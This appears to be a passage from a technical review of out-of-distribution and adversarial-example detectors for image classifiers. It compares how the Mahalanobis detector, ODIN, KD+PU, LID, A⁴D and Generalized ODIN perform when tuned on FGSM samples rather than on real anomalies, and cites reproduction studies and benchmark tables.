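| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2 | 86.2 → 70.5 | 90.8 → 89.6 |
| | TinyImageNet | 58.9 | 92.4 → 87.1 | 95.0 → 94.9 |
| | LSUN | 66.6 | 96.2 → 92.9 | 97.2 → 97.2 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7 | 70.6 → 39.8 | 82.5 → 62.2 |
| | TinyImageNet | 17.6 | 42.6 → 43.2 | 86.6 → 87.2 |
| | LSUN | 16.7 | 41.2 → 42.1 | 91.4 → 91.4 |
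| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 32.5 | 86.6 → 40.3 | 96.4 → 75.8 |
| | TinyImageNet | 44.7 | 72.5 → 69.6 | 97.1 → 95.5 |
| | LSUN | 45.4 | 73.8 → 70.0 | 98.9 → 98.1 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 20.3 | 62.7 → 12.2 | 91.9 → 41.9 |
| | TinyImageNet | 20.4 | 49.2 → 33.5 | 90.9 → 70.3 |
| | LSUN | 18.8 | 45.6 → 31.6 | 90.9 → 56.6 |

Six more pairs use networks trained on SVHN. There the Mahalanobis detector caught at least 94% of the anomalies with either tuning.

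Tuning on FGSM examples instead of OOD data lowers the detection rate by very different amounts across networks and datasets. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, the detector catches 91.4% of LSUN pictures with either tuning. On the ResNet trained on the same data, its detection rate for house numbers falls from 91.9% to 41.9%. Over all 18 pairs, the average falls from 94.7% to 86.2%, and five pairs account for nearly all of the loss. One of the five is the ResNet with CIFAR-100 and LSUN, which the paper's introduction uses to advertise the method. The introduction gives the 90.9% rate from OOD tuning, but FGSM tuning lowers it to 56.6%.

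Tuning on FGSM samples also hurts ODIN, which scores 12.2% on house numbers, below the softmax baseline's 20.3%. ODIN is identical to the baseline when T = 1 and ε = 0, and both values were among the options, so the tuning led to settings worse than leaving ODIN's changes off. On the DenseNet trained on SVHN, ODIN's results after FGSM tuning match the baseline's to the decimal, as we would expect if the search had selected T = 1 and ε = 0.

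### How far the comparison with ODIN holds

Lee and colleagues conclude that their detector, tuned on FGSM samples, still beats ODIN. When ODIN is also tuned on FGSM samples, this is true for all 18 pairs, by both TNR and AUROC. They also say that their detector beats an ODIN tuned on real OOD samples. By TNR, this is true for 15 of the 18 pairs. In the other three, the anomalies are house numbers, and their detector's TNR is 62.2% against ODIN's 70.6% on the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, and 75.8% against 86.6% and 41.9% against 62.7% on the two ResNets. By AUROC, ODIN also wins on LSUN with the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100.

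Their broader claim, that tuning without OOD samples maintains the detector's performance, is too strong, though it fits the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and the networks trained on SVHN. Beating ODIN is a weak test of a detector that is supposed to work unattended, because ODIN does badly in the cases where the comparison matters most. A developer without OOD samples can't tell from the FGSM samples alone whether the detector will maintain its performance on their network.

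The losses are also hard to reproduce. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, repeated the experiment with an implementation based on the original code. Their AUROCs almost exactly match the original ones with OOD tuning, but some differ widely with FGSM tuning. On house numbers, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 reached 67.5% instead of the original 95.5%, while the one trained on CIFAR-100 reached 93.2% instead of 84.4%. On LSUN, the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 reached 65.4% instead of 82.3%. FGSM tuning is not a safe way to set up a detector when its results vary this much between two runs of similar code, even if its average is acceptable.

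*IGEOOD* (Gomes, Alberge and colleagues, 2022) tested the same two architectures on a wider range of anomalies, including textures, other scenes and images of letters and digits. The Mahalanobis detector, with both additions, caught 81.1% of anomalies on average after OOD tuning and 77.0% after FGSM tuning. The drop was again largest for the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, from 70.4% to 57.4%. FGSM tuning reduced detection less than in the original experiment, but the rates after OOD tuning were also lower. Detection also varied widely between kinds of anomaly, with a standard deviation of 30 points on that ResNet even after OOD tuning.

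A developer might prefer to tune on whatever real OOD images are available. Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried this and found that the result depends on which images are used. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, the AUROC for LSUN, a dataset of scenes, is 98.2% when the tuning samples come from LSUN. It falls to 43.4%, worse than guessing, when they come from SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. Tuning on LSUN still gave 92.5% on SVHN.

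Another reason to be careful with the pair that lost nothing is that Lee and colleagues used the shrunken versions of LSUN and TinyImageNet that came with ODIN. Zhang and colleagues leave these out of their benchmark because the images contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A detector that reads early layers is well suited to detecting such artifacts, so the 91.4% may partly measure how well it recognises resized images. On the benchmark's own near-OOD images for CIFAR-100, the ensemble version reached an AUROC of only 46.3%, compared with 58.7% for the single-layer version and 80.3% for the softmax baseline.

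### Why the distance works

The formula assumes that every class has the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi thought this implausible because a softmax classifier compares features mainly by their direction. Each class therefore tends to stretch outwards from the origin along its own line, so the classes cannot all have the same covariance. Kamoi and Kobayashi asked why the detector performed so well despite this wrong assumption.

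They used principal component analysis, which finds the uncorrelated directions in a set of data and orders them by variance. The squared Mahalanobis distance is a sum over these directions,

Σᵢ yᵢ²/λᵢ

where yᵢ is the picture's deviation along direction i and λᵢ is the variance of the training data there. A direction with a tiny variance counts as much as one with a large variance, as the second feature did in the example with dogs and trucks.

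They then separated the directions that matter for classification from the rest. The last hidden layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 has 512 directions. A classifier that used only the first nine reached an accuracy of 94.1%, the same as with all 512, while one that used only the other 503 reached 20.5%. But those 503 directions were more useful for detecting house numbers. The distance over them alone gave an AUROC of 94.1%, slightly above the 93.9% of the full distance. The distance over the first nine gave 88.1%, less than ordinary distance did.

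The detector therefore relies mainly on directions in which normal pictures barely vary but anomalies do, and classification hardly uses these directions. This makes Lee and colleagues' accuracy test weaker evidence for the Gaussian assumption, because classifying well by the nearest mean depends on the few directions that contribute least to detection.

To test whether the detector needs class information, Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted one Gaussian to all the training features, ignoring the labels, and measured the distance to its centre. On the same task, this "marginal" score had an AUROC of 93.9%, or 99.1% with both additions, matching the original in both cases. They concluded that the Mahalanobis detector and ODIN use different information and could be combined by feeding ODIN's score into the logistic regression. The combination usually helped with OOD tuning, but sometimes greatly reduced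 performance with FGSM tuning. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, it lowered the original detector's AUROC from 67.5% to 38.2%. They attributed this to FGSM attacking the confidence that ODIN measures.

The finding doesn't hold for every network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated the analysis on large pretrained image models, with ImageNet as the normal data. In one vision transformer, the low-variance directions accounted for most of the detection performance. Some other models came close to their best result with a few high-variance directions, while others needed nearly all the directions.

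### Why the gradient step works differently here

ODIN's step helps when it raises the scores of normal pictures more than those of anomalies. Kamoi and Kobayashi found the opposite with the Mahalanobis score. On the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the step moved the features of house numbers further than those of normal pictures, so a small step brought the house-number anomalies closer to the training data. Detection improved only at larger steps, because these moved the anomalies past the training data.

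An invented example with a single feature shows how this can happen. A normal picture starts 1 standard deviation from the class mean, and an anomaly starts 2 away. A step of size ε moves the normal picture's feature by 0.5 standard deviations and the anomaly's by 2, and a step three times as large moves each three times as far.

| Step | Normal picture, squared distance | Anomaly, squared distance |
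|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 4 |
| ε | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3ε | 0.25 | 16 |

The small step moves the anomaly exactly onto the class mean, where no distance threshold can detect it. The large step moves it past the mean and far out on the other side. In the real experiment, at ε = 0.01, the average distance was still below its starting value for normal pictures but far above it for house numbers, and the AUROC rose from 98.4% to 99.1%.

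The step can therefore expose anomalies or hide them, depending on its size ε, and one cannot tell from the distances of normal pictures at what size the anomalies begin to overshoot. On some other combinations of network and data, the features of normal pictures moved further than those of the anomalies, and no step size that Kamoi and Kobayashi tried improved detection.

### The detector without its additions

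Most later work has dropped both additions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) notes that researchers now compute the distance from the last hidden layer only, and describes this version as free of hyperparameters. It has no ε or layer weights, so only the threshold needs tuning and no anomaly samples are required.

It is also the version that did worst in the ablation, and its results depend heavily on the network. With ImageNet as the normal data, Müller and Hein measured an FPR of 31.3% on one vision transformer and 58.2% on another that classified more accurately. They traced the difference to the lengths of the feature vectors, which varied far more in the second network than a Gaussian with shared covariance allows. Pictures with short feature vectors got good scores whether or not they were normal. Dividing each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance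 and the distance removes this effect, and consistently improved detection across 44 ImageNet networks.

*MahaVar* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) compares the plain Mahalanobis distance with a version that normalises the features first. On CIFAR-100, the plain distance has an AUROC of 66.9%, well below the softmax baseline's 78.7%, and normalising raises it to 82.8%. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, the plain distance is about level with the baseline, at 80.2% against 80.8%, and normalising raises it to 87.8%. Kim and Yoon's own detector also adds a bonus to the score of pictures that are close to one class and far from all the others, which raises the AUROC by about one more point on each dataset. The size of the bonus is a new setting, and they chose it on a validation set that includes OOD pictures. On one of the ImageNet networks, they also tried a ratio that needs no such setting, and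 its AUROC was slightly higher than the tuned version's, at 88.4% against 88.2%.

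## Detecting adversarial inputs when the attack is unknown

Lee and colleagues designed the Mahalanobis detector to catch both adversarial and unfamiliar inputs. They tested it on four attacks, alongside two detectors made for adversarial inputs. In half of the experiment, the developer had samples of the attack the detector would face. In the other half, the developer had only samples of FGSM, the simplest attack, and the detector faced a different attack.

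### How the attacks differ

FGSM takes a single step, while the other three attacks take many.

The basic iterative method (BIM), from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), repeats small FGSM steps and keeps every pixel value within a fixed distance of the original. It adds noise across the whole image and, in its usual form, continues after the predicted label has changed, so the network ends up very confident in the wrong class.

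*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) searches for the smallest change to an image, by Euclidean distance, that changes its predicted class. The attack stops as soon as the class changes, so the image ends up just past the boundary between two classes, where the network gives both nearly equal scores.

The Carlini-Wagner attack (CW), from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), uses an optimiser to balance the size of the change to the input against success in fooling the network. The resulting change is very small, and the attacker can choose how confident the network should be in the wrong class.

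On the ResNet that Lee and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, the largest change to any pixel value averaged 0.25 for FGSM, 0.26 for BIM, 0.36 for DeepFool and only 0.08 for CW. A detector trained on large changes may miss small ones. BIM may also go undetected if the detector relies on uncertain classifier output.

Different attacks are also easiest to detect at different layers of the network. *Unity is strength* (Craighero, Angaroni and colleagues, 2021) measured how well each DenseNet layer's scores exposed each attack. The middle layers worked best on FGSM and the last layer on BIM, while the best layer for DeepFool and CW depended on the dataset. A developer who fits layer weights on FGSM may therefore give little weight to the layer that would expose BIM.

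### Two rival scores

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, combined two measurements. Kernel density (KD) measures how closely the training pictures of the predicted class surround the input in the last hidden layer. If f(x) is the input's features, and x₁ to xₙ are the training pictures of that class, then up to a constant factor

KD(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ exp(−‖f(x) − f(xᵢ)‖²/σ²)

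The bandwidth σ sets how near a training picture must be to count toward the density estimate. An attack that changes the predicted label from panda to gibbon often leaves the picture far from real pictures of gibbons, so its estimated density is low.

Their other measurement, uncertainty, is for inputs that end up close to the wrong class. They ran the network 50 times with randomly chosen units switched off and recorded how much the output varied. Lee and colleagues replaced this variation with the highest class probability, which the softmax baseline also uses, and called it predictive uncertainty (PU). A logistic regression combines the two measurements into one score, KD+PU.

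Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, measured how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance. Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighbours if the data lie along a line, and quadruples it if they lie on a plane. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) uses this growth to estimate the number of dimensions around an input. With rᵢ as the distance to the i-th nearest of k neighbours,

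LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σᵢ log(rᵢ/rₖ)]⁻¹

If a picture's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, its estimated local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) is about 1.7. If they are at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the estimate is about 12.5. Ma and colleagues expected adversarial inputs to have high LID because an attack can change a picture in any direction, while normal pictures vary in relatively few. The attacked picture leaves the region where normal pictures lie, and its neighbours tend to come from several classes. Their detector computes LID at every layer, looking for neighbours in a random batch of normal pictures, and uses logistic regression to combine the values.

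Neither competing method alters the input, but both still need adversarial images, because the regression is trained to distinguish them from normal ones. The developer also uses these images to choose σ or k.

### Results with and without samples of the attack

Lee and colleagues fitted each detector on 10% of the test samples and evaluated it on the rest. The fitting data included normal images, attacked images and images with random noise. The attacked images came from the attack under test when that attack was treated as known, and from FGSM alone when it was treated as unknown. The Mahalanobis detector used both its gradient step and its layer ensemble.

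The table gives the AUROC for each detector, first fitted on the attack under test and then on FGSM only.

| Network and training data | Attack | KD+PU | LID | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | BIM | 96.8 → 3.1 | 99.7 → 94.6 | 99.8 → 99.5 |
| | DeepFool | 68.1 → 68.3 | 85.1 → 70.9 | 83.4 → 83.4 |
| | CW | 58.7 → 53.2 | 80.1 → 71.5 | 87.3 → 88.0 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | 89.7 → 66.9 | 98.2 → 68.6 | 99.2 → 98.3 |
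| | DeepFool | 68.3 → 65.3 | 70.2 → 69.7 | 77.6 → 75.6 |
| | CW | 57.5 → 58.1 | 73.4 → 72.4 | 87.1 → 86.2 |
| DenseNet, SVHN | BIM | 82.1 → 83.3 | 94.9 → 92.2 | 99.3 → 99.1 |
| | DeepFool | 89.5 → 84.4 | 91.8 → 80.1 | 95.1 → 93.5 |
| | CW | 85.7 → 82.9 | 94.7 → 85.1 | 97.0 → 97.0 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | BIM | 82.3 → 16.2 | 96.3 → 95.4 | 99.6 → 98.9 |
| | DeepFool | 81.1 → 76.8 | 88.5 → 71.9 | 91.6 → 78.1 |
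| | CW | 55.9 → 56.3 | 82.2 → 77.5 | 95.8 → 93.9 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | BIM | 83.7 → 68.9 | 96.9 → 55.8 | 96.9 → 96.4 |
| | DeepFool | 80.2 → 57.8 | 72.0 → 63.2 | 85.3 → 82.0 |
| | CW | 77.4 → 73.7 | 78.7 → 75.0 | 91.8 → 91.0 |
| ResNet, SVHN | BIM | 66.2 → 43.2 | 90.7 → 84.9 | 97.2 → 95.4 |
| | DeepFool | 89.7 → 84.3 | 92.4 → 67.3 | 95.7 → 72.2 |
| | CW | 76.6 → 67.9 | 88.2 → 76.6 | 92.2 → 86.7 |

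On average, KD+PU falls from 77.2% to 61.7%, LID from 87.4% to 76.3%, and the Mahalanobis detector from 92.9% to 89.7%. Some individual drops are much larger. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, LID falls from 96.9% to 55.8% on BIM, little better than guessing. With the ResNet trained on SVHN, the Mahalanobis detector falls from 95.7% to 72.2% on DeepFool, below the 84.3% of KD+PU, the weakest detector on average.

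AUROC falls by less than two points in 14 of the 18 Mahalanobis cases. With CW on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, for example, it falls from 95.8% to 93.9%. Two DeepFool cases on ResNets account for about two thirds of the total loss.

### What an AUROC of 3% means

KD+PU has an AUROC of 3.1%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It separates normal pictures from BIM pictures well but ranks them in the wrong order. Given a random picture of each kind, it rates the BIM picture as more normal about 97 times out of 100.

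At the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of normal pictures, the detector can catch at most 3.3% of the BIM pictures, fewer than if it flagged 5% of all inputs at random. Every picture it catches scores below 95% of the normal ones, so a higher catch rate would push the AUROC above 3.1%.

Reversing the score would raise the AUROC on BIM to 96.9%, about the same as fitting the detector on BIM achieves. But it would lower the AUROC on FGSM from 86.0% to 14.0%, and an operator who doesn't know the attack can't tell which direction to use.

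The likely cause is the uncertainty measurement. Feinman and colleagues compared a version of BIM that stops when the label changes with one that runs well past that point. On CIFAR-10, the network was more uncertain about the altered picture than the original for 83.4% of pictures from the early-stopping version and 74.7% of those from FGSM, but only 4.0% of those from the longer-running version. A detector fitted on FGSM treats high uncertainty as a sign of attack, but the longer-running BIM usually produces pictures that the network is less uncertain about than normal ones.

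Ma and colleagues saw the same reversal when they tested the two measurements separately, and they gave the same explanation for it. When fitted on a one-step attack, a detector using only uncertainty had an AUROC of 2.7% on the long-running BIM, while one using only kernel density reached 89.7%.

### Why the operator can't rely on knowing the attack

The case against the known-attack figures, as a guide to deployment, has four premises:

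1. The operator does not choose the attack.
2. One stream of inputs can contain both unfamiliar and adversarial pictures.
3. Settings that suit one kind of anomaly can do badly on another.
4. Choosing the settings by the type of input presupposes the answer that the detector is meant to give.

If all four hold, the operator must commit to one group of settings before knowing what will arrive, and results from a detector refitted for each attack are too optimistic.

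*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a paper on attacks against speaker recognition, points out that nobody can list every type of adversarial sample an attacker might choose, because they vary with the target model, the attack algorithm and its continuous settings. Attackers who know the detector and design inputs to evade it are a harder test than any fixed list of attacks. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification.

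Medical systems could face mixed streams in practice. Uwimana and Senanayake (2021), in *Out of Distribution Detection and Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, applied the Mahalanobis detector to a system that looks for malaria parasites in blood-cell images. They argue that such a system must handle both adversarial images and images from a different source, and they tested the two kinds separately. The detector caught about 98% or more of the FGSM, BIM and CW images but only 76% of the DeepFool images. An average over attacks could therefore hide a weakness even in a system that faces only adversarial images.

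The KD+PU results for BIM clearly show the damage from unsuitable settings. Settings can also fail when transferred between adversarial and unfamiliar inputs. For example, tuning on FGSM made the Mahalanobis detector miss most house numbers on one network. This premise is the weakest of the four as a general rule, because settings can do badly but many transfer well.

Retuning a detector for each threat is circular because it requires knowing the type of attack in advance. *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) found the Mahalanobis detector less effective on attacks that Lee and colleagues had not studied, and suggested that it needs further tuning for the type of attack. Researchers know the type in an experiment, but the operator of a deployed system does not, and would not need the detector if they could already sort incoming images into normal, unfamiliar,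 FGSM and BIM.

The operator could avoid the choice by running several detectors at once, each tuned for a different anomaly, and raising the alarm if any of them does. But if five detectors each independently reject 5% of normal pictures, together they raise false alarms on about 23%. Stricter thresholds for raising the alarm would lower this rate but miss more anomalies, and the five detectors would still cover only the anomalies the developer had thought of.

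### How far tuning on a simple attack transfers

Lee and colleagues counter that if settings tuned on FGSM also work for more complex attacks, the operator doesn't need to know which attack is coming. Their Mahalanobis results support this in most cases. Kamoi and Kobayashi found similar stability on DenseNets, where the AUROC for an unknown attack was at most 2.5 points lower than when the same attack was known.

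A repeat by Craighero and colleagues, using the same networks, datasets and attacks, was less reassuring. Their Mahalanobis results for known attacks matched the original average of 92.9%, but the average fell to 88.2% when the detector was fitted on FGSM. The result for CW on the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 fell eleven points, from 95.9% to 84.8%, compared with two points in the original experiment. Their LID results for BIM on CIFAR-100 fell to 31.5% on the DenseNet and 46.1% on the ResNet, both below chance.

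Reports on LID also disagree with one another. When Ma and colleagues fitted it on a one-step attack using CIFAR-10, it reached 93.3% on a CW-type optimisation-based attack, compared with 82.4% on the attack it was fitted on. *Interpretable BoW Networks for Adversarial Example Detection* (2019) reported the opposite, with LID falling from 89.3% on FGSM to 66.1% on CW for CIFAR-10, and from 91.2% to 29.1% for MNIST. The networks differed, so each result may be right for its own network, leaving a developer unsure which one applies.

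How well a detector transfers to unknown attacks seems to depend partly on how closely they are related to the attack it was fitted on. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) fitted several detectors on a one-step attack. One of them transferred only to that attack's iterative variants. The paper's own detector transferred much better, and beat the Mahalanobis detector by up to 19 points. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) raises the possibility of a trade-off between fitting a known attack closely and generalising to others. With the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, its detector had an AUROC of almost 100% on FGSM but only 91.5% on BIM, compared with 98.9% for the Mahalanobis detector.

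Detection can also be mediocre even when the loss is small. On the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, the settings transfer with no loss, but the Mahalanobis detector scores only 83.4% on DeepFool with either kind of fitting.

Before deployment, a developer can at least check for transfer by tuning the detector on one published attack and testing it on the others. *FeatureLens* (2025) does this with 16 combinations of different training and testing attacks. This check would have caught the DeepFool failures on ResNets. A developer can also fit the detector on a mixture of attacks, which may prevent errors such as reading low uncertainty as a sign of safety. But the detector has then seen every attack in the mixture, so *NeuroTrace* (2026) does not call its own mixed training "attack-agnostic". Feinman and colleagues, by contrast, described their method as "oblivious to the attack algorithm", although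 they fitted its logistic regression on samples from the attacks they tested.

Tuning a detector on FGSM works for many combinations of network and attack, but its failures are large and hard to predict. FGSM is a sensible choice when a developer must tune on some attack, but good results on it are poor evidence that the detector will catch an unknown one.

### A detector that uses CLIP

A more radical approach is to fit nothing on attacked images. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) present A⁴D, a detector that also does not use the protected classifier. It relies on CLIP, a separate model trained on images and their captions, which turns both into vectors and places matching ones close together. Adversarial changes too small for a person to see still move an image's vector, and they tend to move it in a consistent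 direction.

1. The developer writes ten prompts that describe tampering, such as "An image with noise" and "An image with corrupted pixels", and collects 200 clean images from the dataset in question.
2. CLIP turns the prompts and images into vectors. The cosine similarity, which measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, gives each image ten numbers, one for each prompt.
3. The developer rescales each of the ten to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 over the clean images, then finds the direction v₁ in which the numbers vary most.
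4. For a new image, the detector computes the ten similarities, rescales them in the same way to get u, and calculates the score s = uᵀv₁. A high score means that the image is probably adversarial.

A⁴D does not alter the input or compute gradients, but it must run each image through CLIP as well as the classifier. Experiments support its use of the direction in which clean images vary most, though nothing guarantees that this direction is also the one that exposes attacks.

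Krakover and colleagues tested seven attacks on four classifiers. Besides FGSM, BIM, DeepFool and CW, they used PGD, a close relative of BIM; AutoAttack, which combines several attacks; and Square, which needs only the classifier's outputs. They also ran two versions of the Mahalanobis detector, one tuned for each attack and one without knowledge of the attack. The two versions have identical results on FGSM, as we would expect if the second was tuned on FGSM. The table gives the AUROC for five of the attacks.

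| Classifier | Detector | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool | CW | Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | A⁴D | 99.6 | 99.4 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 93.6 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack known | 67.1 | 99.8 | 55.4 | 55.3 | 62.1 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack unknown | 67.1 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 54.7 | 50.0 |
| ResNet-34 | A⁴D | 94.7 | 96.3 | 85.6 | 86.3 | 95.6 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack known | 91.9 | 77.3 | 68.6 | 71.0 | 67.2 |
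| | Mahalanobis, attack unknown | 91.9 | 18.6 | 38.2 | 38.6 | 42.6 |
| DeiT-Small | A⁴D | 99.2 | 97.8 | 78.6 | 77.3 | 97.8 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack known | 61.5 | 62.5 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 69.1 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack unknown | 61.5 | 60.5 | 48.3 | 47.1 | 51.9 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | A⁴D | 93.8 | 83.2 | 63.5 | 62.8 | 98.2 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack known | 96.5 | 97.7 | 75.1 | 74.6 | 92.0 |
| | Mahalanobis, attack unknown | 96.5 | 98.3 | 57.5 | 59.8 | 90.3 |

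Over all seven attacks, A⁴D averages between 92.5% and 93.3% on three of the classifiers and 85.0% on ConvNeXt-Tiny. On ResNet-34, the Mahalanobis detector without knowledge of the attack ranks most BIM images as more normal than clean ones, the same kind of reversal as with KD+PU. It performs much worse here than in its original experiments. The data and most of the networks are different, and the implementation is new, so A⁴D's lead may partly reflect a weak version of the Mahalanobis detector.

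DeepFool and CW attacks remain difficult to detect. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, A⁴D does only modestly better than guessing on both. Krakover and colleagues found that the changes these attacks make tend to follow the edges of objects in the image, while the other attacks leave something closer to random noise, which CLIP is sensitive to.

Users can set up A⁴D without attack samples, but attacked images were used to design it. The prompts were chosen by hand for their performance on a validation set, and ways of combining the ten similarities were compared on a set that included several attacks. The validation results for DeiT-Small are identical to the main results for that classifier, so the two are not independent tests. The method of combination made little difference, with the best averaging 92.5% and the runner-up 91.5%. The wording of the prompts matters more. "A noisy image" hardly separates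 clean from attacked images, although it means almost the same as "An image with noise".

A⁴D also needs clean images that represent what the system will receive in use, and the paper lists changes in the data as an open problem. The method is designed for adversarial inputs, and the reported tests compare attacked images with clean ones, so they don't show how it would handle a stream that also contains unfamiliar subjects. Because several of its prompts describe noise, it might also flag an ordinary grainy photograph. Feinman et al. and Ma et al. guarded against this in their own detectors by treating images with random noise as normal.

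## Generalized ODIN: choosing the perturbation from normal data only

A developer who tunes on FGSM samples doesn't need to find OOD pictures, but the settings then depend on one attack. *Generalized ODIN*, by Hsu, Shen and colleagues, keeps ODIN's gradient step but chooses ε with a rule that uses only normal pictures. It also changes the classifier's output layer to produce a better score. A developer can add the ε rule to other detectors that have a gradient step, but the new output layer requires retraining the classifier.

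### A rule that uses only normal scores

For each candidate ε, the developer alters every picture in a normal validation set, scores the altered copies and adds up the scores. The rule picks the ε with the highest total:

ε* = argmax_ε Σₓ S(x̂), where x̂ is the altered copy of x

The calculation doesn't require class labels or a detection rate. Hsu and colleagues try only six values of ε (0.0025, 0.005, 0.01, 0.02, 0.04 and 0.08) and use the same one for all anomalies, whereas Liang and colleagues chose one for each OOD dataset.

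Here is the rule on an invented validation set of three pictures:

| ε | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 1.95 |
| 0.005 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 2.08 |
| 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 2.26 |
| 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.65 | 2.34 |
| 0.04 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.60 | 2.12 |
| 0.08 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 1.53 |

The total is highest at 0.02. But the candidates are far apart, and if the true peak is at 0.014, a step of 0.02 overshoots it. Hsu and colleagues suggest halving the chosen value to reduce this risk, which gives 0.01 here.

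The candidate step sizes do not include zero. Adding it would change little, because a small enough step along the gradient raises the score of almost any picture. The rule therefore always selects a step that alters the input, even when the detector would work better without one.

The candidates may also start too high. ODIN's best ε for most photographs on its CIFAR-10 DenseNet was 0.0014, and the smallest value the rule can return, after halving, is 0.00125. *A Novel Data Augmentation Technique for Out-of-Distribution Sample Detection using Compounded Corruptions* (2022) also chose ODIN's ε on normal pictures alone, using 1,000 of them. For DenseNets it settled on 0.0016 with CIFAR-10, 0.0012 with CIFAR-100 and 0.0006 with house numbers. (Implementations can scale pixel values differently, so these figures may not be exactly comparable.)

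### When higher normal scores don't improve separation

Hsu and colleagues argue that an ε that greatly raises the scores of normal pictures "should be sufficient to create a distinction in score". They rely on Liang and colleagues' observation that the perturbation tends to raise the scores of normal pictures more than those of unfamiliar ones.

Suppose the three pictures in the example average 0.60 before the step and 0.75 at ε = 0.01. An unfamiliar picture of a car might go from 0.50 to 0.55, which widens its gap from the normal average, but one of a wolf might go from 0.50 to 0.80, above that average. The rule returns the same ε in both cases.

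Even when the step helps, the rule maximizes something slightly different from the separation between normal pictures and anomalies. Let A(ε) be the average score of normal pictures and B(ε) that of the anomalies. The rule picks the ε where A peaks and its slope is zero, but the gap A − B is widest where A and B have equal slopes. If the anomalies' scores are still rising when A peaks, the gap has already begun to shrink, and a smaller step would separate the averages better. This could easily happen with softmax scores, because normal pictures start closer to the maximum score. Halving ε then helps for a reason unrelated to the spacing of the candidates. If the anomalies' scores are already falling when A peaks, a larger step would be better and halving hurts. Kamoi and Kobayashi saw scores fall like this with the Mahalanobis score, when large steps pushed anomalies past the training data.

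Sometimes detection works best without a perturbation. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) varied the step size ε for ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector and a third detector called KLoS, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data. A well-chosen step improved detection of house numbers, but the step improved none of the three detectors on LSUN, TinyImageNet or STL-10 (a collection of everyday objects). Larger steps also made all three worse at flagging the classifier's mistakes on normal pictures, which matters to a developer who wants one detector to catch both anomalies and misclassifications.

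### Splitting the confidence in two

Softmax probabilities assume that the picture belongs to one of the known classes. Hsu and colleagues make this assumption explicit. If d stands for "x is in-distribution", the rule for conditional probability gives

p(y | d, x) = p(y, d | x) / p(d | x)

In Generalized ODIN's example, an unfamiliar picture has a probability of only 0.1 of being in-distribution, and of 0.09 of being both in-distribution and in the top class. The classifier outputs 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, which is high even though both probabilities are low. A normal picture with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.855 would also get 0.9. The numerators, 0.09 and 0.855, would easily distinguish the two pictures, but an ordinary classifier outputs only the quotient.

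They therefore build the quotient into the network. Each logit becomes

fᵢ(x) = hᵢ(x) / g(x)

where hᵢ(x) is a number for class i and g(x) is one number between 0 and 1 for the whole picture. The idea is that h should behave like the numerator and g like the probability of being in-distribution. Training uses the ordinary class labels and loss. Afterwards the detector normally uses the largest hᵢ(x) as its score. Dividing every class by the same g doesn't change which class wins.

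There are three versions of h. DeConf-I uses an inner product, as an ordinary classifier does. DeConf-E uses the negative squared distance between the picture's features and a learned centre for each class. DeConf-C uses the cosine of the angle between the features and a learned direction for each class.

No training label identifies anomalies, so the network has to learn the split indirectly. It can reduce its loss by raising the correct h or by shrinking g, which magnifies all the logits. Raising h is easy for a typical panda but harder for an unusual one, where shrinking g is the easier way to reach a confident prediction. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the network only tends to learn the intended split this way and that the method does not guarantee it.

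The tendency holds only loosely in the paper's own results. With g as the score, the DeConf-I version of a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 averaged an AUROC of 97% over six collections of photographs. On CIFAR-100, the g of DeConf-C averaged 46%, which is worse than guessing. Strong dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, raised that to 80%. So g does not reliably measure whether a picture is in-distribution, and the probabilities are better understood as the motivation for the design than as a description of what the network learns.

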